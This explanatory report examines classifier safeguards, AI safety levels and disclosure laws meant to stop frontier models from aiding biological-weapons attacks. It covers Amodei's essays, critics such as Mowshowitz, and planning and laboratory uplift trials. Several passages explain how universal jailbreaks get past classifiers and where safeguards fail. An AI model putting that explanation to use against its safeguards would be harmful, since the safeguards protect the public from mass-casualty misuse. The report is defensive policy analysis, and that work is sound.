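# Classifier safeguards and tiered safety levels for frontier AI: the proposals and their critics

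## What is being proposed and what it assumes

Developers of advanced AI use classifier safeguards and tiered safety levels to try to keep people from using their models to cause mass harm. Companies designed both mainly around the fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon who otherwise could not. In 2025, California and New York added a third measure by passing laws that require large developers to publish how they manage such risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for all three and has done the most to combine them into a single programme.

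### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Such a model can learn virology without anyone intending to teach it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team explains that the training data include scientific papers and books, so a model picks up genetic engineering techniques from them.

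The developer's first defence is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Its weakness is that the refusal and the dangerous knowledge sit in the same network, and an unusual prompt can bring out the knowledge without triggering the refusal. A way of prompting that does this is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks yield one answer and then stop working. A universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field, which worries developers more because making a weapon takes many steps.

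A safety classifier scores text as permitted or restricted and can block it. It is either a separate, usually smaller model or a readout of the main model's internal states. It only screens text, so a user who has jailbroken the main model must still get the request, the answer or both past the classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the best-known design. Classifiers use extra computing power and produce false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that they block.

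Whether these proposals are worthwhile depends partly on uplift, which is how much more likely, or how much faster, a person is to succeed at a task with AI than with other available help. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. It also depends on whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, the numbers set during training. With a closed model, users send their requests to the company's computers, where the company can run a classifier. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

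### The three proposals and who advances them

Under the classifier proposal, companies offering frontier models would screen inputs and outputs for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has done so since May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several other developers released models in 2025 with additional protections because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. These protections differ in kind. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on biological weapons for its Muse Spark model. That figure alone does not show whether the refusals came from a classifier or from the model's training.

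Safety levels are meant to settle when a model needs such protection. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was based on if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance to apply given safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. Each set of safeguards has a numbered AI Safety Level, or ASL, and ASL-3 is aimed chiefly at chemical and biological misuse. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors would copy one another's precautions, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the underlying idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies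 with a published safety framework, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The legal proposal is to make those voluntary documents mandatory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic supported, require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union has a related code of practice under its AI Act. Some lawmakers trust the companies much less. US Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, complained to Common Dreams that the country was relying on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

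### Amodei's case

The fullest single statement by an advocate is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei is an interested party, because Anthropic sells the technology whose dangers he describes and already pays for the safeguards he would like every competitor to pay for.

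Amodei's argument about biological weapons starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's point that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. Amodei adds that people with the ability may be less likely to have the motive. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers in large numbers. He grants exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of the attackers he discusses used a contagious agent, which he attributes to lack of ability.

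A sufficiently capable model would break the correlation between skill and motive, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the same argument but cautions that the warnings rest on limited evidence.

Amodei worries less about a model that gives out a fact than about one that acts like technical support, guiding a person of ordinary ability through a complicated process over weeks or months and helping to fix whatever goes wrong. This is his threat model, meaning his account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. It also determines what he counts as a failure of the safeguards. In a footnote he remarks that casual jailbreakers sometimes think they have beaten Anthropic's classifiers when they extract a single item, such as a virus's genome sequence,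 but that the classifiers are meant to stop long, interactive assistance.

Amodei recalls sceptics saying in 2023 that Google already supplied everything the models did. He replies that a search engine never supplied the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were going beyond what Google offered on some steps. Sceptics then said that models offered theory and could not help with the whole process of acquiring a weapon. He responds with Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025, which suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Those results led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. By January 2026 he believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could take someone with a science or engineering degree in a field other than biology through the entire process.

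Other critics would rather put the barrier elsewhere, especially at the companies that make DNA to order. Amodei favours mandatory screening of these orders. He points out that the United States had no federal screening requirement, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Even if screening were required, he would treat it as a complement to safeguards on models.

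Amodei says he has rarely heard the objection he rates highest, which is that people who could use AI to make a weapon might not bother. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and takes months of careful work, for which most disturbed individuals lack the patience. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and committed terrorists have shown plenty of patience. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he claims that across millions of people and a few years, the chances add up to a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties that could reach the millions.

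Amodei says that Anthropic trains Claude on a document of values that contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Because "all models can be jailbroken", the company added a classifier as a second line of defence. In some models the classifiers take up close to 5% of the total cost of inference, which is running a model to answer its users. Amodei says that this cuts into Anthropic's margins and that the company will keep paying.

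That expense leads him to consider legal requirements. Some competitors have classifiers and some do not, and he sees nothing that requires companies to keep theirs. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by removing its classifiers, whatever the others do, while the public bears the added risk. Voluntary standards and outside evaluation may help, but he thinks defence may ultimately require government action.

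In January he asked governments for modest action. They should begin with transparency, so that everyone can see what developers test for and what they find, and write narrower binding rules once the evidence shows where the danger lies. He was wary of going further because, he says, Anthropic had learned repeatedly from its own Responsible Scaling Policy that rules written early tend to fix on the wrong things. Biological weapons were a partial exception, where he thought the time for targeted legislation "may be approaching soon". He also saw some chance of international agreement on them, as even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. He expected less from vaccines, air purification and other defences against the pathogens themselves. A pathogen spreads on its own, whereas a society has to organise detection and treatment across a whole population, so it has to rely mainly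 on prevention.

Amodei's position has since hardened. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks had arrived and that it was time to go beyond transparency. He proposed a system based on the US aviation regulator, in which qualified third parties would test the largest models for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and the government could block a release. Anthropic's companion proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, keeps published safety frameworks as its base and adds regular risk reports and independent evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that under the company's draft bill the government could step in to block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

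In September, Amodei went beyond safeguards and called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. That same month he urged the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he kept to his January reasoning about misuse, holding that whether someone can use a model to build such a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them.

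### The six assumptions

Amodei's essay, the safety levels and the disclosure laws depend on one another and, together, on six assumptions. Most of these assumptions can be partly true. For example, a classifier can block some of the dangerous help, and a law can cover some of the companies, so an assumption that only partly holds may reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

1. AI gives real help to people who would cause mass harm. This takes both uplift and someone with the intent to use it. If either is missing, the safeguards burden companies and legitimate biologists and prevent no attacks.

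2. Classifiers block most of that help at a tolerable cost, counting both the computing bill and the false positives. If they do not, determined users get the help anyway, or the expense and the wrongly blocked work push companies to loosen the safeguards.

3. Developers can define dangerous capability and measure it in time, which in practice means before they release the model. If they cannot, strong safeguards arrive after the danger does, or land on models that never needed them.

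4. Companies act when a model crosses a threshold, even when acting delays a product or costs them customers. If they do not, a safety framework describes what a company once intended and has no effect on what it sells.

5. Law brings in the companies that would not act by themselves. Amodei put the worry plainly in November, in a passage quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*: "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If the law misses that company, the least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone.

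6. The same help is not freely available elsewhere, whether from an open-weight model, a foreign service or the published literature. The term for what is at stake is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, including other AI models. If an equally useful source stands open, a would-be attacker whom a classifier turns away goes there instead, however well the other five links hold.

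## The biological-weapons scenario and its premises

The first of the six assumptions is that AI gives real help to people who would cause mass harm. It covers two scenarios with different attackers and different weapons, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, defines both.

### Who attacks, with what, and where AI comes in

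In the scenario for non-novel weapons, the attackers are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. They want a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage but lack the know-how. A model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes AI's role as raising novices to the level of experts, with help well beyond what the public internet offers.

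The novel-weapons scenario replaces the novice with a well-funded team developing a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The team has none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take such a weapon from design to deployment, and a model crosses the threshold when it can stand in for one. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those it would have had using the best AI models of 2023, so a new model can cross the threshold even if competitors already offer the same help.

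Anthropic has applied this definition to Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, and concluded that the model could not replace the specialist. *Review of the CB risk determination* is an outside assessment of the public evidence for that conclusion.

A novice depends on the model for almost everything and cannot easily check its answers, so unreliable help may be nearly useless. A team of trained biologists can spot errors and fill gaps, so it may gain a lot from even a partial answer. Anthropic therefore recommends a higher standard of safeguards for novel weapons, under which even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

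### Why biology

Anthropic's earlier assessments covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the analysis in its February report, reasoning that limited access to materials hinders their makers more than lack of knowledge does. Language models supply knowledge, which can speed up chemical and biological work much more. The company still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

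Anthropic gives pathogens that could start a pandemic priority over other biological and chemical weapons. It expects that a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to step in, whereas a contagious pathogen can reach that scale after one successful release. To convey the possible damage, the report cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025.

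Cyberattacks are harder to set aside, because AI plainly helps with them. Anthropic answers that defenders can build robust protection against cyberattacks but have far fewer options against a pathogen, which may also arrive without warning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that pandemic pathogens should come first among chemical and biological threats, but he finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks developers have to deal with cyber risks in practice anyway.

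Another reason for the focus is that the institutions meant to prevent biological attacks have assumed that the necessary expertise is rare and slow to acquire, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. If AI makes that expertise common, those institutions lose a protection they never had to provide themselves.

These reasons all concern how bad an attack could be and how hard it would be to stop, not how likely one is. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. Its argument is that a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss still gives a large expected harm. The probability is therefore worth examining closely.

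### How much depends on the number of steps

Anthropic's case for using classifiers against novices starts from how long the project would take. *Constitutional Classifiers* sets out three conditions for significant uplift to a non-expert. The model's information must be reliable, because a novice usually cannot tell whether an answer is right. The model must also help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and its help must be detailed and specific. The February report adds that Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

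A simple model shows why the number of questions matters. Suppose a project has N necessary steps, and the attacker completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the whole project is then p^N. The values of p and N below are illustrative and were not measured from any real project.

If a project has ten steps and an attacker with an unrestricted model has a 90% chance of completing each one, the attacker finishes the project about 35% of the time. If a classifier blocks or spoils enough answers to cut the chance per step to 60%, the attacker still completes most individual steps but finishes the project only 0.6% of the time. On these numbers, a classifier that often fails still prevents almost all of the projects that would otherwise succeed.

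The result depends heavily on there being ten difficult steps. If the attacker could manage eight of them without help, the same drop from 0.9 to 0.6 on each of the other two would reduce overall success from 81% to 36%, which leaves a great deal of risk.

Retries weaken the effect too. If an attacker has probability p of completing a step on each try and can try three times, the chance of getting through that step is 1 − (1 − p)^3, which is 0.999 when p is 0.9 and 0.936 when p is 0.6. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore reduces the chance of completing all ten steps only from about 99% to 52%.

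| Illustrative assumption | Success at 0.9 per try | Success at 0.6 per try | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hard steps, one try each | 35% | 0.6% | about 58-fold |
| Two hard steps, one try each | 81% | 36% | about 2-fold |
| Ten hard steps, three tries each | 99% | 52% | about 2-fold |

The retry case somewhat overstates the attacker's chances. A person has to notice that the first attempt failed before trying again, and Anthropic argues in its point about reliability that novices often can't. Three attempts based on the same misunderstanding are also not independent. But a patient attacker with money for supplies would get some second chances, so a calculation that allows none will overstate what a classifier achieves.

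The scenario also assumes that the steps are independent. Universal jailbreaks violate this assumption because they raise the chance of success at every step, which is why developers particularly worry about them. If one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that restores the chance to 0.9 per step, while the other nine remain at 0.6, average success over ten steps is about 4%, and the attackers with the jailbreak account for nearly nine in ten of the successes. Averaging the chances first, to 0.63 per step, would give a prediction of only about 1%.

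The same arithmetic applies to measurements of uplift. Over ten steps, a model that raises the chance of success at each step by about 7% doubles the chance of finishing. Small advantages compound, which supports the worried side. But Amodei's "doubling or tripling" could be trivial or disastrous depending on the starting point, since doubling 0.6% gives 1.2% and doubling 35% gives 70%. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about ratios. Modest speed-ups do not worry him much, because AI will speed up nearly all intellectual work. He worries more about speed-ups of ten times or more, and most about people doing things they could not otherwise have done at all.

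He also challenges the assumption that attackers need months of help. An attacker may be stuck on one or a few specific problems that a single conversation might solve, as in the two-step case in the table. Anthropic concedes part of the point. It has no confident view on whether a novice could draw up a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help, but it expects that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing help. Its classifiers are meant to block brief requests as well, but the company is less confident that they reduce the risk much if brief help is enough.

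### Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons

In February, Anthropic wrote only that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would require several individually unlikely events and that the whole sequence was highly unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 estimates that each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, and that each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon, mostly on purpose, at 5–20% per decade. The resulting total is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade.

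For a single attacker, multiplying the three low figures gives a risk of 1 in 200,000, and the three high figures give 1 in 500. Anthropic's low and high totals are each ten times larger, which implies about ten potential attackers. The total depends on the number of attackers as much as on any of the percentages, so twenty attackers would double the risk.

If a catastrophe cost $28 trillion, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for COVID-19, a risk of 1 in 50 per decade would mean an expected loss of about $56 billion a year. A risk of 1 in 20,000 per decade would mean about $140 million a year, 400 times less. Anthropic anticipates damage at least ten times that of COVID-19, which would raise both figures at least tenfold. Both figures cover the whole risk from novel weapons, but a safeguard on a model can remove only the risk that the model adds.

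Mowshowitz objects to each of the ranges. He thinks an attempt rate of 1–10% is rather low given the historical record, at least if the attackers are large nations that believe they could succeed. He notes that Anthropic itself thinks an attempt is probably happening, and the February report did cite credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. The chance of success, he suggests, depends on how much help AI gives and how many attempts each attacker can make. He calls the figure for use "crazy low", especially for accidental release.

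Mowshowitz is also suspicious of the method. An argument that something is unlikely because it needs a series of unlikely events can make almost anything look safe, and this series has only three events. The events also influence one another. If AI made success more likely, more governments and groups would think an attempt worthwhile. He thinks Anthropic is wrong to treat 1 in 50 as the pessimistic end when it admits to being so uncertain about the threat model, and he would put the risk higher than that even without AI.

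The factors are multiplied together, so objections like these change the total in proportion. For example, if half of the ten attackers made an attempt and the other two factors stayed at Anthropic's high values, the risk would be about 1 in 10 per decade. Mowshowitz offers no ranges of his own, and his judgements are no easier to check than the company's. But he points out that the practical conclusion may not depend on who is right, since a 2% risk per decade is already enough to make the problem very important.

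*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives an outside estimate of the risk from lone attackers, based on historical cases, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. It considers a hypothetical AI system that raises the share of science graduates able to make a fairly complex virus by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. Such a system might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a cost of about $100 billion.

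The increase of 0.85 percentage points implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A yearly risk of 1.0% is five times the top of Anthropic's range for novel weapons, about 0.2% a year. The two estimates are for different events, and GovAI's holds only if AI produces the assumed gain in ability. Still, the comparison suggests that an attack by a single attacker with a known pathogen could be more likely than one with a novel weapon.

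### Skill, motive and materials

Much of the disagreement about novices concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced laboratory worker notices that something looks wrong before being able to explain why. Sceptics doubt that anyone can learn this from text on a screen. In the model above, lacking this skill limits the chance of success at each step, however good the instructions are. If a novice with perfect instructions still failed each of ten steps half the time, the whole project would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Anthropic says experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, and gives this as one reason it cannot translate its test results into real-world risk. In its planning trial, every participant made critical errors even with the model's help.

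In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From these they identify the elements of success in such projects, which they argue language models can describe. They report that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance, in conversation, for producing a live virus from commercially obtained synthetic DNA. They conclude that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

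Their argument is strongest against the claim that laboratory skill cannot be put into words at all. If a model can describe what to do, what to expect and how to recognise failure, some of what sceptics call tacit knowledge has simply not been written down. But the conversations do not show whether a novice could follow the guidance, and one man's success with explosives is limited evidence about virology. Company tests do not easily fill this gap, because developers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether such tests measure how far a model could help amateurs develop a weapon. Only tests with people working in a laboratory can settle how much skill a model can replace.

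Lack of motive is a separate barrier. Mowshowitz, who is generally more worried about AI than the companies are, writes that very few people want to carry out such attacks even in theory, and that those who do face many obstacles and mostly fail to act. He concludes that probably nobody will carry out an attack until well after AI has made it possible for some of the people who would want to. If he is right, an attack is less likely in any given year, but a long period without one would not prove the models safe, since they could already have made an attack possible.

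Amodei's reply, that motives change and some terrorists are patient, shows that some potential attackers exist but not how many. GovAI's calculation starts with the number of people who have both the resources and the intent, so an error in that number carries through to its estimate of deaths. Recent evidence about intent is ambiguous. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked users working "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Those users were scientists rather than unskilled attackers, and the fact that their work could support weapons development does not prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

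The bottleneck may also be materials. Anthropic sets nuclear weapons aside because their makers run short of materials, and a critic can ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who needs a laboratory, equipment and supplies. If it does, AI leaves the hardest step unchanged, and controls on suppliers would achieve more than controls on chatbots. People worried about the scenario answer that biological materials are much easier to get. Brent and McKelvey's test case began with DNA that a customer can buy, and Amodei complains that the sellers' screening is weak. This is a reasonable answer for DNA, but it doesn't show that an isolated novice could equip and run a laboratory. The objection has little force for novel weapons, because Anthropic's definition already assumes a team with millions of dollars.

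### What a fixed scenario can miss

Defining the attackers and weapons this precisely makes the risk easier to test, but a developer may then overlook dangers outside the definitions. Mowshowitz worries that companies come to treat their chosen examples as the only threats that matter. He raises this mainly about AI systems that cause harm on their own, but he has a similar concern about the current threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic narrowed to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers this a reasonable primary scenario but is uneasy about making it the only one. For instance, a model might greatly speed up a team that already had its specialist.

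The definition of non-novel weapons has a similar gap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because they could already make them. He mostly rejects this, arguing that making a difficult project much easier still matters, and that calling a group "well-resourced" comes close to assuming it could have made the weapons without AI.

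These choices shape the classifiers, since a developer trains them on the uses described in its threat model. Anthropic acknowledges assuming that attackers will want the kinds of help it has chosen to refuse, though it describes those categories as quite broad. It also considers whether someone could learn enough from a series of innocent-looking questions, but thinks this unlikely because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics.

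One defence of the fixed scenario is that making a weapon is more predictable than most of the dangers people attribute to AI. Mowshowitz grants that there may be a fixed set of pathways and bottlenecks, which a developer could list and check one by one. Anthropic also says it watches for changes in the number of potential attackers, the complexity of the process and how long an attacker would need access. This defence works better for known weapons than for new ones. As of February, Anthropic had not worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to a team designing a novel weapon.

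## What trials and real cases show about AI help

Researchers have gathered four kinds of evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons. In a knowledge test, they ask a model questions about biology. In a planning trial, volunteers write a plan for obtaining a weapon, some with a model's help and others with only the internet. In a laboratory trial, volunteers do physical work with harmless materials. The fourth kind is observed misuse, the record of what real users have asked a company's models to do.

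Knowledge tests are quick enough for developers to repeat with each new model, but they are the least like an actual attack. Laboratory trials are much closer to one but take much longer. The largest ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Only observed cases of misuse can involve people who want to cause harm, but these cases have no control group, so nobody can tell how the same people would have done without AI.

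### Knowledge tests

The most informative public test is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025. Its 279 questions ask how to fix virology lab procedures that have gone wrong, and many include images. Ho and Berg, in a critique for the research group Epoch AI, say the questions are meant to have no answers on the internet and often depend on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of them.

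The experts scored low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. On a question with five statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 22% of the time. With 86% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 47%. A model can therefore double the experts' score by being only moderately more accurate on individual statements.

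Models outscored experts on the VCT early and have kept improving. By May 2025 Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate safe models from worrying ones, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 48.3% in early 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the Beam model among the highest scorers on the 107 questions without images, where experts average 21.1%. It also cautions that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

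Anthropic's results on questions about weapons themselves were less striking. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 such questions, and Anthropic set its threshold of concern at beating experts on 27 of them. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than each of two earlier Claude models. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Still, the result suggests that a model's skill at weapons questions may not rise in step with its general virology skill.

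Testing a model alone also doesn't show whether a novice could get the same answers from it. Zhang and colleagues examined this by giving eight sets of biology tasks to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on long computing tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

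Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Scores from experts using the internet were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse from the models. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use the same models better could gain more from them.

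The study shows that a novice can get expert-level answers from AI and recognise enough of them to do well on an examination. Few people took part, some had experience testing language models, and everyone knew whether they had AI. More importantly, nobody had to use an answer in a laboratory, where a wrong choice can waste a week.

### Planning trials

Early planning trials found little benefit from AI help. In 2024 RAND published an experiment in which 12 teams spent 80 hours each planning a biological attack. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that teams with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI published its own text-based study of GPT-4 the same year and measured gains too small to be statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

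Anthropic got a different result with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 outside participants up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

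Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was just below 2.8 times, which Anthropic considered too close to rule out the danger, so it used ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable because the measurement was imprecise. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control group's score and the Opus 4 group's. If the control group's true score were at the top of its range and the Opus 4 group's at the bottom, the uplift would be 1.3 times (50% against 38%). In the reverse case, it would be 6.3 times (76% against 12%). Those extremes are unlikely, but the trial was too small to establish whether the true figure was above or below 2.8.

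A plan that scores 63% covers more of the key steps than one that scores 25%, but it does not have a 63% chance of working. Every participant made critical errors, although Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. If Amodei's "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" comes from this trial, he is treating a grade for planning as a probability of success.

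Ho and Berg also criticised the thresholds that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. One was five times the control group's score of 25%, which would be 125%. The alternative was a gain of 80 percentage points, which would require a score of 105%. Neither is possible if the scale ends at 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale or the grading rubric.

This was part of Ho and Berg's wider critique of the biological tests at eight AI companies. They found that published question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly saturated most of these tests, and for most of the remaining evaluations the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to know what was measured. Secrecy about dangerous details explains some of this, but the companies also left out harmless information, such as how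 hard the testers had tried to bring out a model's abilities. Ho and Berg pointed out that a company has a reason to test lightly or report selectively, since a worrying result means more precautions. They found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Anthropic did best in the comparison, with ten evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and credited only Anthropic with a trial involving people, although Ho and Berg mention one that Meta ran for its earlier Llama 3 model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what a company should disclose so that outsiders can interpret its chemical and biological tests.

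Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. The tests barely addressed the sceptics' objections about manual skill and access to a laboratory.

### The largest laboratory trial

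In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but even the participants without AI did surprisingly well, as did the rest, so there was little room for Claude to help. Their success also cast some doubt on the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing laboratory work.

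A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 153 people to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio funded the trial and advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

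The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also practised measuring small volumes of liquid and measured genetic material. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques.

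The researchers tried to recreate the conditions of a novice working without a teacher. Each participant could use a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, without safety classifiers.

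Only four of the 77 participants with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval or P value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
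| Core tasks, later statistical model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, later statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval in the first row matters more than the ratio. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, and the data are compatible with AI cutting that rate to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were far too high for novices, but in both, AI slightly more than doubled the rate, and the trial did not rule out a doubling.

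So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect an effect only about 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and 73% of the time if it tripled them.

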